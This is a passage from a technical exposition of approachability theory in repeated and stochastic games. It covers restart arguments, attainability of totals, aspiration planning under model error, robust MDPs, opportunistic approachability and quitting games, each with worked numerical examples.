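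*A differential game on Wasserstein space* (Perchet and Quincampoix, 2018) gives another proof, which shows more clearly where the value comes from. V(s, g) is the final distance to S under best play when the average at time s is g. Over a very short time, the players compete only over how fast V changes, which is a single number, so by von Neumann's minimax theorem it doesn't matter which of them commits first at that moment. V is then the only solution of a certain partial differential equation with final values d(g, S).

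Finding v for a particular set can be much harder than checking Blackwell's conditions, because the best action may depend on the time and the current average. In the stall game, for example, the agent commits to one part of the target at the halfway point, after seeing how many customers came.

Vieille's theorem also assumes that the agent can observe what happens. Perchet showed in 2011 that if the agent only receives signals about the opponent's actions, even a closed convex set can be neither weakly approachable nor weakly excludable. Perchet and Quincampoix prove a version of the theorem for targets that are suitably compatible with the signals.

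### Restarting the clock

In an ordinary repeated game, knowing the horizon does not make any more closed convex sets approachable. If such a set is not approachable, the opponent can exclude it by playing the same mixed action in every round. This works for any number of rounds, so the set is not weakly approachable either.

An agent can also handle an unknown horizon by repeating a strategy for a known one. Suppose it can end every game of n rounds within ε of S in expectation. It then plays in blocks of n rounds, ignoring earlier blocks each time. After k blocks, the overall average is the mean of the k block averages. Because S is convex, the distance of this mean from S is at most the mean of the block averages' distances, so the expected distance is at most ε. During the next block, the unfinished part makes up less than 1/(k + 1) of all rounds so far and adds at most 2L/(k + 1) to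 the distance.

Bauso, Lehrer and colleagues (2012), in *Attainability in Repeated Games with Vector Payoffs*, state this restart argument for all closed sets, but it needs convexity. In the stall game, suppose one block has an average payoff of (0.5, 0.2) and the next, twice as long, has an average of (1, 0.5). Both averages are in the target set, but the overall average, (0.83, 0.4), is 0.17 away from the set. This doesn't affect their main theorem, which uses the argument only for convex sets.

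To make ε shrink as well, the agent has to lengthen the blocks over time, for instance by doubling them. If a strategy for n rounds brings the average payoff within c/√n of the target, running it in blocks of length 1, 2, 4 and so on brings the overall average within about 2.4c/√N at the end of each block, where N is the total number of rounds so far.

Perchet warns that doubling the block length can fail if a strategy is good only at the end of its block. A doubled block eventually makes up about half of all rounds played, so a bad stretch in the middle can pull the average away from the target. He solves this by using strategies that also limit the distance to the target during the block. Another solution is to repeat each block length many times before doubling it, so that an unfinished block never has much weight in the average.

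Perchet calculates how much the bound weakens when the horizon is unknown, for a target in which d averages should all be at most zero and payoffs lie between −1 and 1. A strategy tuned to N rounds keeps the expected value of the largest excess at or below 2√(log d / N). Doubling, which doesn't require knowing the horizon, gives a bound of (4 + 2√2)√(log d / n) for every n, about 3.4 times as large.

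Restarting requires the same game to be available at the start of every block. If an action can permanently end play, weak and uniform approachability can differ even for convex sets.

### When the total itself must reach a set

The total payoff can matter even in tasks with an opponent and no fixed end. Bauso and colleagues give the example of a distributor with two warehouses. The payoff is the change in stock, so the total payoff is the stock itself, and the opponent is the market demand. The distributor wants to keep the stock near a certain level. An average change that tends to zero does not ensure this, because the stock can still grow without limit as long as it grows more slowly than time.

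They call a closed set Y attainable if there is a time T by which the agent can bring the total as close to Y as it likes, and then keep it there. With G(t) for the total at time t, the definition is

∃T ∀ε > 0 ∃σ ∀ω ∀t ≥ T : d(G(t), Y) ≤ ε.

The same T must work for every tolerance, though the strategy may depend on the tolerance. Time is continuous, and each player observes the history only at moments set in advance. Payoffs accumulate at rate r(p, q), the expected payoff from the current mixed actions, so the total is not random.

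Their main theorem describes attainability in terms of Blackwell's conditions. A closed convex set Y is attainable exactly when there are a number α > 0 and two approachable sets C and C′ with

αC + Cone(C′) ⊆ Y,

where Cone(C′) contains all non-negative multiples of points in C′. The agent first approaches C for a time α, which brings the total close to αC. It then approaches C′, so that the total only moves in directions that keep it in Y. For example, an agent that can guarantee an average saving of at least EUR 2 per day can attain total savings of at least EUR 100. It takes α = 50 days and can go on saving afterwards.

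If Y is bounded, the total cannot keep moving in any direction. The conditions then become:

- the point 0 is approachable, so that the agent can hold the total where it is
- for some δ > 0, the scaled set δY is approachable, so that the agent can reach Y in time 1/δ

For single points, one can compare these conditions directly with Blackwell's half-space condition. Let

v(u) = min over p of max over j of ⟨u, r(p, j)⟩

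be the lowest score in direction u that the agent can guarantee. Rewritten in this notation, the conditions are:

| Target | The average can approach it if | The total can attain it if |
|---|---|---|
| The point 0 | v(u) ≤ 0 for every u | v(u) ≤ 0 for every u |
| A point x other than 0 | v(u) ≤ ⟨u, x⟩ for every u | v(u) ≤ 0 and v(u) ≤ δ⟨u, x⟩ for every u, with one δ > 0 |
| Every point | never, since payoffs are bounded | v(u) < 0 for every u other than 0 |

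Bringing the long-run average to a target does not guarantee that the total stays near that target, or vice versa. If every payoff is 1, the average is 1, but the total passes 1 and never comes back. If the agent can freely choose a payoff of +1 or −1 at each step, it can reach a total of 5 and keep it within 1 of that, but the average then tends to 0.

The distributor can attain any stock level. Per unit of time, it can order or send back up to 5 units for each warehouse, while vendors take at most 2 from each warehouse and return at most 3. The distributor can therefore raise both stocks by at least 3 per unit of time or lower them by at least 2, whatever the vendors do. Starting from empty warehouses, it can have 9 units in each by time 3.

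The agent doesn't need to hold the total after an episode ends. In the continuous-time model, lemmas from the same paper imply that the agent can bring the total arbitrarily close to a convex set Y at a given time α if and only if Y/α is approachable. This is easier than attaining a bounded target because 0 doesn't have to be approachable, but the agent must be able to react as often as it likes.

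In the coin-matching game, v(u) = 0 for every u, so the point 0 is attainable in continuous time. The agent keeps the total at 0 by playing heads and tails in equal proportion at every moment. When the game is played in separate rounds, each coin shows only one side, so the total moves away from 0 and its distance from 0 grows like √T.

Even without random drift, a total that is attainable in continuous time can be unattainable in separate rounds. Bauso and colleagues consider a game in which the payoff is the sum of the agent's choice of +2 or −2 and the opponent's choice of +1 or −1. Since v(u) < 0 for every u other than 0, every total is attainable in continuous time. To stay near 0, the agent pushes down when the total is positive and up otherwise, and checking more often makes the overshoot as small as it likes. In separate rounds, every payoff is odd, so the total is at least 1 away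 from 0 after every odd number of rounds. The same rule still keeps the total within 3 of 0 for ever. This is far better than in the coin-matching game, because the agent can always move the total at least 1 in the direction it chooses.

Even in continuous time, the agent cannot correct some small errors. Suppose "up" gives a payoff of 1 or 0, "down" gives 0 or −1, and the opponent chooses whether the agent gets the higher or the lower payoff. Whatever the agent does in the first moments, the opponent can make the total slightly positive or negative, and then stick to its choice so that the total never moves back towards 0. The agent can make this error as small as it likes by reacting sooner, so 0 is attainable. But no single strategy makes the total converge to 0 against every opponent, which is why the definition lets the strategy depend on ε.

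The common deadline T also restricts which points are attainable. In another of their examples, the agent can bring the total as close to the point (1, 1) as it likes and keep it there, but the time this takes has no upper limit as the tolerance shrinks. No single T works for every tolerance, so the point is not attainable.

The stall game shows that a total can be much easier to keep in a target than an average. The two parts of the target now refer to total time open and total sales, with no upper limit on sales. The agent keeps the stall open until time ½. If total sales are then at most ¼, it closes for good. Otherwise it stays open until time 1 and then closes for good. The totals don't change after closing, so they stay in the target, although the average keeps falling towards (0, 0). The target is therefore attainable, but neither it nor any scaled version of it is approachable.

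Bauso and colleagues leave open which non-convex sets are attainable in general and which totals an agent can attain when play proceeds in separate rounds.

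## Adversaries, known probabilities and wrong models

Blackwell's strategy needs no probabilities for the opponent's actions, but it guarantees only the long-run average. The aspiration planner's guarantee covers a single episode only if the transition probabilities are correct.

### One action for every opponent

In a version of the diagonal game with more choices, the agent picks any number p from 0 to 1, the opponent picks any number q from 0 to 1, and the payoff is the vector (p, q). The target S is again the diagonal, where p = q. Consider two statements about a single round:

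∀q ∃p : (p, q) ∈ S,

∃p ∀q : (p, q) ∈ S.

The first condition holds because the agent can reply to any q with p = q, but the second fails because no single p equals every q. Abernethy and colleagues use this game to show that the order of the quantifiers matters. They call a set response-satisfiable if it meets the first condition, which lets the agent learn q before choosing p, and satisfiable if it meets the second.

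If the agent has to choose p first, the opponent can choose whichever of 0 and 1 is further from p, so p and the opponent's number differ by at least ½. The agent's best choice is p = ½.

The difficulty can also arise with a single payoff component, as when the same game has payoff p − q and target {0}. Von Neumann's theorem makes the two statements equivalent if the target is a half-line. For example, p = 0 guarantees p − q ≤ 0, and p = 1 guarantees p − q ≥ 0. Guaranteeing the target {0} requires the same p to guarantee both inequalities. An aspiration such as "exactly 2.5 apples" also sets both a lower and an upper bound, so it can run into this problem even with one metric.

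The minimax theorem also gives an exact test for a single round. Suppose S is closed, bounded and convex, and let the opponent choose a direction u together with q. Some mixed action p keeps the expected payoff in S against every q if and only if, for every probability distribution over pairs (u, q), the agent has a p for which the average of

⟨u, r(p, q)⟩ − h(u)

is zero or less. Blackwell's half-space condition covers only the distributions in which u is fixed, and the dual condition only those in which q is fixed. In the diagonal game, the opponent can toss a coin between the pair u = (1, −1), q = 0 and the pair u = (−1, 1), q = 1. The average is then ½ · p + ½ · (1 − p) = ½ for every p, so the set fails the test.

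After T rounds, copying the opponent's last number keeps the average within 1/(√2 · T) of the diagonal, as in the version with two choices. Starting with ½ halves this bound, and no strategy can guarantee a smaller one. Let D be the sum of the differences p − q before the last round. The opponent can make the final sum either D + p(T) or D + p(T) − 1. These differ by 1, so at least one has an absolute value of ½ or more.

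Approachability requires the agent to commit, before the opponent moves, to one strategy that works against any opponent. This is harder than choosing a strategy against a known opponent. But unlike a single action, a strategy can react to the opponent's earlier moves.

Playing the best reply to the opponent's past actions does not always achieve the target average. *Opportunistic Approachability and Generalized No-Regret Problems* (Bernstein, Mannor and Shimkin, 2014) describes a game in which the agent scores 1 for matching the opponent's action and 0 otherwise, and aims for an average of at least ½. Suppose the agent plays whichever action the opponent has used more often, and plays 1 after a tie. If the opponent alternates between 0 and 1, starting with 0, the agent is wrong in every round after the first. Blackwell's strategy avoids this by randomizing.

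### A bus that is less reliable than expected

The planner's proof averages over the next states using the model's probabilities. If those probabilities are wrong, the expected Total can miss the target even if the agent follows the algorithm exactly.

In the market trip, the agent can aspire to 2.5 apples by taking the bus and aiming for 3.75 at the market, or by mixing walking with staying at home. The plans have the same expected Total only if the bus really arrives in time with probability 2/3:

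| True probability that the bus arrives in time | Expected apples, bus plan | Expected apples, walk or stay at home |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.75 | 2.5 |
| 2/3 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 1/2 | 1.875 | 2.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 2.5 |

An opponent who controls the bus can choose any row, so the bus plan may yield nothing. The other plan relies on the agent's own random draw and on walking, which always works.

When the true probability is 1/2, the target is still feasible by bus, but only if the agent aims for 5 apples at the market. It has no reason to do so, because one successful ride is consistent with a probability of 2/3.

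The planner's freedom to choose among actions can therefore help when its model is wrong, provided that the selection criterion accounts for model error. But the short-sighted variance criterion from Dima and colleagues favours the bus, which is more sensitive to the model.

Dima and colleagues suggest that an agent with an imperfect model could explore, for instance by considering how much information it expects to gain from an action. If the true probability is 2/3 and the agent has watched the bus on 100 days, its estimate has a standard error of about 0.047. With an aspiration of 3.75 apples at the market, this is an error of about 0.18 apples. But the agent has to make these observations before the trip, since it takes the bus only once during the episode.

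### How model errors add up

Write P̂ for the model's transition probabilities and P for the true ones. During an episode, keep track of the sum

G(t) = all Deltas so far + e(s_t),

where e(s_t) is the agent's current aspiration. This sum starts at e(s₀) and ends at the Total τ, because the aspiration is zero in a terminal state. With a correct model, its expected change in each step is zero. With a wrong model, the expected change after action a in state s is

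Σ [ P(s′ | s, a) − P̂(s′ | s, a) ] · [ f(s, a, s′) + e(s′) ], over all next states s′.

The exact error in the expected Total is the expected sum of these changes over the states and actions of the real episode. The agent's random choice between actions adds no error, because the agent controls those probabilities.

Suppose that the model never misjudges the probability of any set of next states by more than ε. Suppose also that, for any given state and action, the possible values of f(s, a, s′) + e(s′) lie within a distance R of one another. If the episode has at most T steps, then

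‖E[τ] − e(s₀)‖ ≤ ε · R · T.

On the bus, ε = 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6, R = 3.75, and only one step is uncertain, so the bound is 0.625 apples, exactly the difference between 2.5 and 1.875.

The same argument works for several metrics and for aspiration sets if e(s) is the expected future Total that the model predicts for the agent's policy. If this prediction lies in S at the start, the true expected Total is within εRT of S.

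The range R often grows with the horizon too. If a single metric changes by between 0 and 1 in each step, the possible values differ by at most k when k steps remain. Adding up the errors gives the bound

ε · (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = ε · T(T + 1)/2.

This quadratic growth can occur. Suppose a machine makes one item a day and has a 0.1 percent chance of breaking for good each morning, but the agent's model puts that chance at zero. Over 100 days, the agent expects 100 items, but the true expectation is about 95.1. The loss of about 4.9 items is close to the bound of 5.05. If each breakdown stopped production only for that day, the expected loss would be 0.1 items.

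If the user knows that the model's error in the expected Total is at most B, a safety margin keeps the true expected Total in S. The user gives the planner only those points of S that are at least B away from everything outside S. This works only if S has such points, and the shopping errand's target has none.

Blackwell's strategy also relies on a model, the payoff table. But if every entry in the table is wrong by at most η, an average calculated from it is wrong by at most η, however long the game lasts. The error in the sum can grow to ηT over T rounds.

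### Aspirations for a range of models

Instead of trusting one probability, the user may know only a range, for example that the bus arrives in time with a probability between 1/2 and 2/3. Robust Markov decision processes are models for planning with such ranges. The usual goal is to maximize one expected score under the least favourable transition law that the user permits. Backward induction then becomes

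W(s) = max over a of min over permitted P of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · [ f(s, a, s′) + W(s′) ].

This calculation assumes that an imagined opponent can choose the law separately for every state and action. The assumption, known as rectangularity, can be too cautious. For example, if the agent takes the same bus on several days, the calculation lets the bus's reliability change from day to day, even if the user knows it is constant.

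A worst-case score is enough for a target such as "at least 2.5 apples". For two-sided targets or several metrics, the robust version of an aspiration is

∃π ∀P : the expected Total under π and P lies in S.

A single policy must work for every law, because the agent doesn't know which law is true and so can't choose a policy to suit it. The quantifiers are in the same order as for a satisfiable set in the diagonal game.

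Suppose the bus is the only option. If the agent aims for m apples at the market, its expected Total is between m/2 and 2m/3. It can reach exactly 2.5 by choosing m = 5 if the probability is 1/2, or m = 3.75 if it is 2/3, but no m works for both. With a target of 2.25 to 3 apples, m = 4.5 works for every probability from 1/2 to 2/3. In general, the upper end of the target has to be at least 4/3 of the lower end.

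The planner's rule for passing on aspiration sets can be adapted to this stronger demand. After choosing action a, the agent would need sets 𝓔(s′) for the next states such that

Σ P(s′ | s, a) · [ f(s, a, s′) + 𝓔(s′) ] ⊆ 𝓔(a) for every permitted P.

In the example, 𝓔(a) can be the interval from 2.25 to 3 when the agent boards the bus. The next set is {4.5} if the bus arrives in time and {0} if it doesn't. If the agent also mixes actions as before, the proof by induction still works, and the expected Total lies in the initial aspiration set under every permitted law. This holds even if the opponent changes the law from step to step in response to what has happened.

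When several laws are possible, each policy produces a set of expected Totals, one for each law, and the whole set must fit inside S. Dima and colleagues fix a single environment, so their feasibility sets do not show whether any policy meets this requirement. A given policy can be checked with a separate backward induction for each flat side of S, which finds the law that pushes the expected Total furthest across that side. Finding a policy that passes every check is harder, because the best action for one side may be the worst for another.

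If the opponent can choose every next state freely, the condition becomes

f(s, a, s′) + 𝓔(s′) ⊆ 𝓔(a) for every possible s′.

Outcomes then no longer average out through chance in the environment. For an agent that never randomizes, meeting a convex target in expectation against such an opponent is the same as bringing the realized Total into the target every time. An agent that randomizes can still average over its own choices, such as whether to walk or stay at home.

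### What a predictable opponent makes possible

Knowing how the opponent will play can also allow much stronger guarantees. Suppose the opponent in the coin-matching game always shows heads, and the agent knows this. If the agent alternates between heads and tails, it receives +1 and −1 in turn, so its total is 0 after every even number of rounds and never more than 1 away from 0. If the agent tosses a fair coin instead, the typical distance of its total from 0 after T rounds grows like √T.

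The advantage depends on how predictable the opponent is. Suppose a machine shows heads with a known probability q above ½, independently in each round. Whenever the total is positive, the agent shows tails, and whenever it is negative, the agent shows heads. The total then moves towards 0 with probability q. In the long run, the probability that it is exactly 0 after an even number of rounds is

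(2q − 1)/q.

This is 100 percent for q = 1, about 89 percent for q = 0.9 and 33 percent for q = 0.6. For a fair coin it is 0 percent, even though the agent knows the odds.

### Opportunistic approachability

An agent may also face an opponent without knowing beforehand that the opponent is predictable. Bernstein and colleagues study strategies that are safe against every opponent but reach a better target if the opponent turns out to be restricted. They call this opportunistic approachability.

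In one of their examples, both players choose 0 or 1. The payoff is 2 if both choose 0, −2 if both choose 1, and 0 otherwise. The agent wants an average payoff of at least 1 or at most −1. Suppose the opponent chooses 0 with probability q in every round. If q is above ½, the agent can choose 0 every round and average 2q. Otherwise, it can choose 1 every round and average −2(1 − q). Either way, the average is in the target, so the target meets the dual condition.

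But the target isn't convex, and an opponent who adapts can prevent the agent from approaching it. The opponent chooses 0 whenever the average so far is negative and 1 otherwise. The payoffs then never lower a negative average or raise a positive one, so the average tends to 0.

An opportunistic strategy starts from a response function p*, which assigns to each q a reply whose expected payoff is in the target. Let Q be a convex set of mixed actions to which the opponent restricts itself. The agent's average should then approach

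R(Q) = all weighted averages of the payoffs r(p*(q), q), for q in Q.

If q stays between 0.7 and 0.8 in the example, R(Q) is the interval from 1.4 to 1.6, which lies inside the target. If q can take any value, R(Q) is the interval from −2 to 2, so the agent's only guarantee is the range of possible payoffs.

The agent doesn't need to know Q or test for it. In each round it makes a calibrated forecast y of the opponent's next action and plays p*(y), as in Perchet's strategy for convex sets. If the opponent's mixed actions stay in Q, the forecasts must also stay close to Q, because each one matches an average of those actions and Q is convex. Bernstein and colleagues prove that this works even if the opponent sometimes leaves Q, as long as the average distance of its mixed actions from Q tends to zero.

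If the response function jumps, the agent may have to accept a larger set. When q is exactly ½, forecasts slightly above and below it lead to opposite replies. The proof then guarantees only an average between −1 and 1, even though either reply alone would meet the target.

Mixed actions are hard to observe, so Bernstein and colleagues also define restrictions by how often the opponent plays each move within blocks of rounds. Under this definition, an opponent who repeats the sequence 0, 0, 1 can count as restricted to q = 2/3.

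A more accurate forecast can then lead to a worse result. A forecaster who always announces a probability of 2/3 for action 0 is calibrated. The agent replies with 0 every time and receives 2, 2 and 0, an average of 4/3. A perfect forecaster is also calibrated, but the agent then plays 0, 0 and 1 and receives 2, 2 and −2. Its average of 2/3 misses the target.

Bernstein and colleagues therefore use a forecasting algorithm in which the probability of announcing each forecast changes more and more slowly. They prove that the agent then approaches the smaller set if the blocks have bounded length or grow slowly enough.

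**Rewards with a cost limit.** In the paper's main application, an agent maximizes its average reward while keeping its average cost below a limit. It aims to do as well as the best fixed mixed action that meets the limit, given how often the opponent actually played each action. The set of outcomes that achieve this target is generally not convex, and no strategy can guarantee the target against every opponent. The opportunistic strategy keeps the average cost within the limit in the long run and guarantees a weaker reward target, obtained by making the set convex. If the opponent is suitably restricted, the strategy also achieves the original target.

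*Blackwell's Approachability for Sequential Conformal Inference* (2025) applies the same approach to prediction sets, which should contain the true outcome a chosen share of the time without being unnecessarily large. The paper restricts the adversary so that meaningful goals for their size are attainable.

### How quickly the agent can benefit

Bernstein and colleagues give a convergence rate of order 1/√n after n rounds for forecasts calibrated up to a fixed tolerance. *Efficient Opportunistic Approachability* (Marinov, Mohri and colleagues, 2026) attributes a much slower rate to the same method, n^(−O(1/d)), where d is the dimension of the opponent's action set.

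With a fixed tolerance, the forecaster chooses from a fixed grid of possible forecasts, and the error beyond the tolerance shrinks like 1/√n. To make the whole error vanish, the forecaster has to keep refining the grid. Each halving of the spacing multiplies the number of grid points by about 2^d, and the forecaster needs enough rounds to calibrate them all.

Marinov and colleagues avoid calibration by dividing the game into epochs. At the start of each epoch, one learning algorithm chooses a direction in which the average payoff has been too large. A second algorithm chooses actions that keep the payoff in this direction low. At the end of the epoch, the agent computes the payoff of the ideal reply to the opponent's average action in that epoch. This average is in Q because Q is convex, so the ideal reply's payoff is in R(Q). The first algorithm uses the gap between this payoff and the actual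 payoffs to choose its next direction.

If there are K epochs of T/K rounds each, the two algorithms contribute errors of order 1/√K and 1/√(T/K). With K = √T, both are of order T^(−1/4). Marinov and colleagues also present a slower computation with a better rate, and a method for low dimensions that assumes the opponent will stay within the convex hull of its past actions:

| Method | Order of the error | Rounds for an error of 0.1, ignoring constants, logarithms and dimension |
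|---|---|---|
| Efficient, any dimension | T^(−1/4) | 10,000 |
| Possibly exponential computing time, any dimension | T^(−1/3) | 1,000 |
| Efficient, opponent's action set has at most two dimensions | T^(−1/2) | 100 |

These rates require all of the opponent's actions to lie in Q. If a share ε of them may lie outside, the error bound grows by a term of order (ε · m)^(1/3), where m is the dimension of the agent's action set. For m = 1, one exception per thousand rounds can add about 0.1 to the bound, again ignoring constants. The algorithms for this case generally need computing time exponential in the number of payoff components, unless the ideal payoff changes smoothly with the opponent's action.

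Lee and colleagues derive algorithms for gradient equilibrium that have smaller error bounds when the gradients are predictable. Predictability helps their agent reach the same target faster, whereas it helps an opportunistic agent approach a smaller target.

An opponent who repeats one mixed action is like an environment with fixed but unknown odds. An opportunistic agent can eventually do as well on average as if it had known the odds, but a short episode may end before it has learned enough. Marinov and colleagues prove that some dependence on the dimension is unavoidable. In their example, the opponent asks a new yes-or-no question in each of d rounds and chooses the answers at random. An agent that knew the answers would average a payoff of 1, but any agent that has to guess them has an expected average of 0, because no answer helps with the next question.

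## Actions that cannot be undone

An agent that follows Blackwell's strategy can always correct its average later, because every round offers the same choices and payoffs. In many tasks, however, an action also changes the situation the agent faces next. The agent can still correct its average if the earlier situation eventually returns, but otherwise one early action can permanently determine the outcome.

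### Games that return to a reference state

A stochastic game is a repeated game with states. The current state and both players' actions determine the payoff vector and the probabilities of the next state. Without an opponent, the game is a Markov decision process. Mannor and Shimkin (2004), in *A Geometric Approach to Multi-Criterion Reinforcement Learning*, study how an agent can steer its average payoff in a stochastic game.

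They assume that the game has a reference state s* to which play always returns. Let ℓ be the number of rounds until the game next enters s*. There must be a finite number N such that

E[ℓ²] < N from every starting state, whatever strategies the two players use.

The opponent can delay the return to s* but cannot prevent it. With finitely many states and actions, this holds if s* can be reached from every other state whenever both players stick to one fixed action per state.

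The stretch between two visits to s* is a cycle, and it plays the part of a single round in Blackwell's theory. The payoff of a cycle is

φ = E[sum of the payoffs in the cycle] / E[ℓ].

Dividing the expected payoff per cycle by the expected cycle length weights each cycle by its length. Suppose half of all cycles last one round and have a total payoff of 1, while the others last nine rounds and have a total payoff of 0. The average cycle then has a payoff of 0.5 and lasts five rounds, so the long-run average payoff per round is 0.1.

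The agent steers as follows:

1. When the game enters s*, compute the average payoff so far.
2. If the average lies outside the target, find the nearest point of the target and the hyperplane through it, as in Blackwell's strategy.
3. Choose a policy whose cycle payoff φ lies on the target's side of the hyperplane whatever the opponent does.
4. Follow this policy until the game returns to s*.

If a suitable policy exists for every point outside the target, the average converges to the target with probability one against every opponent. For closed convex targets, Mannor and Shimkin credit Shimkin and Shwartz with an exact test. The agent can approach the target if, for every opponent policy that depends only on the current state, it can bring φ into the target by mixing its own policies of the same kind. Otherwise, the opponent can exclude the target. The test is Blackwell's dual condition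 with policies in place of actions.

The guarantee does not include a single deadline that holds against every opponent. Mannor and Shimkin point out that Blackwell's definition included such a deadline, and that only some of their own algorithms provide one.

Those algorithms are for an agent that doesn't know the payoffs or the transition probabilities. One covers the possible steering directions with a finite grid and learns a separate policy for each direction in the grid. To come within ε of the target, it needs on the order of (1/ε)^d directions, where d is the number of payoff components. With two components, halving ε quadruples the number of directions.

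Their example is a temperature regulator. The numbers here are made up. Suppose the long-run average temperature should lie between 19 and 21 degrees. Depending on the weather, a cooler brings the temperature to between 12 and 16 degrees, and a heater brings it to between 24 and 28. Each must run for a while once it is on. The temperature itself is never between 19 and 21 degrees, but the agent can bring the average into that range by cooling whenever the average so far is above 21 and heating whenever it is below 19.

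Mannor and Shimkin suggest also monitoring the momentary temperature, using an extra payoff component that equals 1 whenever the temperature is outside some wider range and 0 otherwise. If the average of this component tends to 0, so does the share of rounds in which the temperature is outside the range. That may be enough for an office, but in a greenhouse a single night of frost can kill the plants, even though its share of all nights also tends to 0.

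Waiting for the reference state can slow steering, since a large system may rarely return to it. Kamal (2010), in *A vector minmax problem for controlled Markov chains*, therefore lets the agent change its policy at other times. The agent keeps each steering policy for a period roughly proportional to the time already played, because later rounds move the average less. Kamal assumes that the system is ergodic under every fixed pair of policies, so its long-run behaviour does not depend on where it starts. The results of Milman (2006), in *Approachable sets of vector payoffs in stochastic games*, also apply only to ergodic games.

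Manor and Shimkin's report *Generalized Approachability Results for Stochastic Games with a Single Reachable State* relaxes the assumption that play returns to s* under all strategies. It requires only that a player who wants to return has a policy that ensures it. Without any such assumption, exact conditions for approachability are extremely hard to obtain, because what the agent can guarantee depends on the state it is in. The agent can still approach a target if the usual conditions hold from every starting state, but many approachable targets don't meet this requirement.

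### A planner that never returns

Dima and colleagues assume the opposite, that the agent can never return to a state it has left. Because the same situation can't recur, their planner balances the possible courses of one episode against one another, as in the bus example, although only one of them will happen.

To fit an episode into Mannor and Shimkin's framework, one can let the terminal state repeat forever. If there is only one terminal state, the recurrence assumption holds, because every strategy reaches that state and returns to it in every later round. But the long-run average is then the payoff of the terminal state, and nothing that happened during the episode affects it. With two terminal states the assumption fails, because the agent can never get from one to the other.

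Games with several possible endings are therefore the better model for an episode in which one action decides the outcome.

### Quitting actions

Flesch, Laraki and Perchet (2016), in *Approachability of convex sets in generalized quitting games*, study repeated games in which some actions, called quitting actions, cannot be undone. Once either player uses one, both players must repeat their current actions forever, so the payoff stays the same in every later round. The game is then said to be absorbed. If only one player has quitting actions, the game is a Big Match, named after a game Gillette introduced in 1957.

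In the simplest example, the target is {0} and the agent has two actions, which pay −1 and +1. Both are quitting actions, so the first one played fixes the payoff for every later round. If the agent chooses by tossing a fair coin, its expected payoff is 0 in every round and its expected average is on target, but its realized average stays at −1 or +1.

The agent tosses only once, unlike in the coin-matching game, so the results cannot average out. Flesch and colleagues mainly study the expected average, so they offer the same kind of guarantee as the aspiration planner.

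Approachability can require either the expected average or the realized average to approach the target, at a known horizon (weak approachability) or at every late round (uniform approachability). The realized-average versions, which Flesch and colleagues call almost-sure, require the agent to come within ε of the target with probability at least 1 − ε, either at the known horizon or throughout all late rounds. For convex targets, all four notions are equivalent in ordinary repeated games and in ergodic stochastic games. They all differ in games with quitting actions.

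In a variation on the simplest example, the agent receives −1 per round until it quits and +1 per round from then on. If it knows that the game lasts 1,000 rounds, it can quit after 500 and get a realized average of exactly 0. Without a known horizon, its realized average tends to +1 if it ever quits and to −1 if it never does. It can still easily control the expected average by tossing a fair coin at the start to decide whether to quit at once or never.

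### The same payoffs with different exits

Several of the examples in Flesch and colleagues share one payoff table. The agent picks x and the opponent picks y, each either 0 or 1, and the agent receives x − y:

| | Opponent picks 0 | Opponent picks 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent picks 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Agent picks 0 | 0 | −1 |

The target is {0}. As in the diagonal game, the dual condition holds because the agent can match the opponent's probabilities. Whether the agent can approach the target depends on which actions are final:

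| Quitting actions | Can the expected average approach 0? |
|---|---|
| None | Yes, uniformly |
| The agent's 1 | Weakly, but not uniformly |
| The opponent's 0 | No, not even weakly |
| All four | No, not even weakly |

Without quitting actions, the agent can again copy the opponent's last number, and even the realized average tends to 0. If all actions are quitting actions, the first round determines the result, and the agent must choose its probability without knowing the opponent's.

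Suppose the agent's choice of 1 is the only action that cannot be undone. Copying the opponent's previous action then fails badly. If the opponent plays 1 and then 0, and the agent starts with 0, the agent receives −1 in the first round, copies the 1 in the second, and receives 1 in every round from then on. Blackwell's usual strategy fails in the same way, because it also picks 1 after a payoff of −1.

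An agent that knows the horizon can spread out the risk. Suppose the game lasts N rounds and the opponent tosses a fair coin every time. Before quitting, the agent receives −½ per round on average. When it quits, its payoff is frozen at 0 or 1 with equal probability, which is ½ on average. The agent should therefore spend half of the game on either side of the decision, in expectation. It can do so by quitting in round t with probability

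1 / (N − t + 2),

provided it has not quit before. This makes every round equally likely to be the one in which it quits, and the expected average is exactly 0.

For an unknown opponent, the agent makes a calibrated forecast q of the probability that the opponent picks 1, and quits with probability

q / [ (1 − q)(N − t + 1) + q ].

When q = ½, this equals the formula above. Against an opponent who always picks 0, the forecasts tend to 0, and the agent hardly ever quits. For forecasts very close to 1, the agent replaces q in the formula with a number slightly below 1, which adds a small error. Flesch and colleagues prove that a strategy of this type brings the expected average as close to the target as desired if the known horizon is long enough.

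The strategy depends on the game actually ending at round N. Let N = 1,000, and suppose the opponent tosses a fair coin for 500 rounds and then always picks 0. By round 500, the agent has quit with a probability of about ½:

- If it has quit, its average over the 1,000 rounds is about +¼ in expectation.
- If it hasn't, it has lost about 250 in total. Once its forecasts have adjusted, it stays in the game and receives 0 per round, so its average at round 1,000 is about −¼.

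The two cases cancel at round 1,000. If play continues, the agent that has quit still receives ½ per round in expectation, while the agent that has stayed receives nothing, so the expected payoff across both cases is ¼ per round. By round 10,000 the expected average is about 0.23, and it keeps rising towards ¼.

No other strategy avoids the problem. Suppose the opponent tosses a fair coin for ever, and let Q be the probability that the agent eventually quits. The expected average tends to

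½ · Q − ½ · (1 − Q) = Q − ½.

To stay within 0.1 of the target, the agent needs Q ≥ 0.4, so by some round n it has quit with probability at least 0.3. An opponent who knows the agent's strategy can toss coins until round n and then always pick 0. Up to that round, the agent cannot tell the two opponents apart, so it is just as likely to have quit. Afterwards, its expected payoff per round is ½ if it has quit and at least 0 if it hasn't, so its expected average ends up at 0.15 or more. So for any strategy the agent uses, one of the two opponents keeps the expected average at least 0.1 away from 0.

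Even an agent that knows the horizon cannot guarantee a realized average near 0. Against a fair coin, quitting after a share s of the game gives an average of about −s/2 or 1 − 3s/2, with equal probability. For every s, at least one of these is ¼ or more away from 0. An agent that never quits averages about −½.

Now suppose the opponent's 0 is the only final action. While the opponent picks 1, the agent loses 1 each time it picks 0. The agent can avoid this loss by picking 1, but if the opponent switches to 0 in that round, the agent receives 1 forever.

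Let t be the share of a long game that has passed, x(t) the probability with which the agent picks 1, and H(t) its total loss so far divided by the number of rounds in the whole game. If the opponent quits at time t, the expected final average is

(1 − t) · x(t) − H(t).

To keep this at or below ε, the agent must choose x(t) ≤ (ε + H(t))/(1 − t). Since H grows at the rate 1 − x(t), the agent loses least by always choosing the highest permitted probability, which works out as

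x(t) = ε − ln(1 − t).

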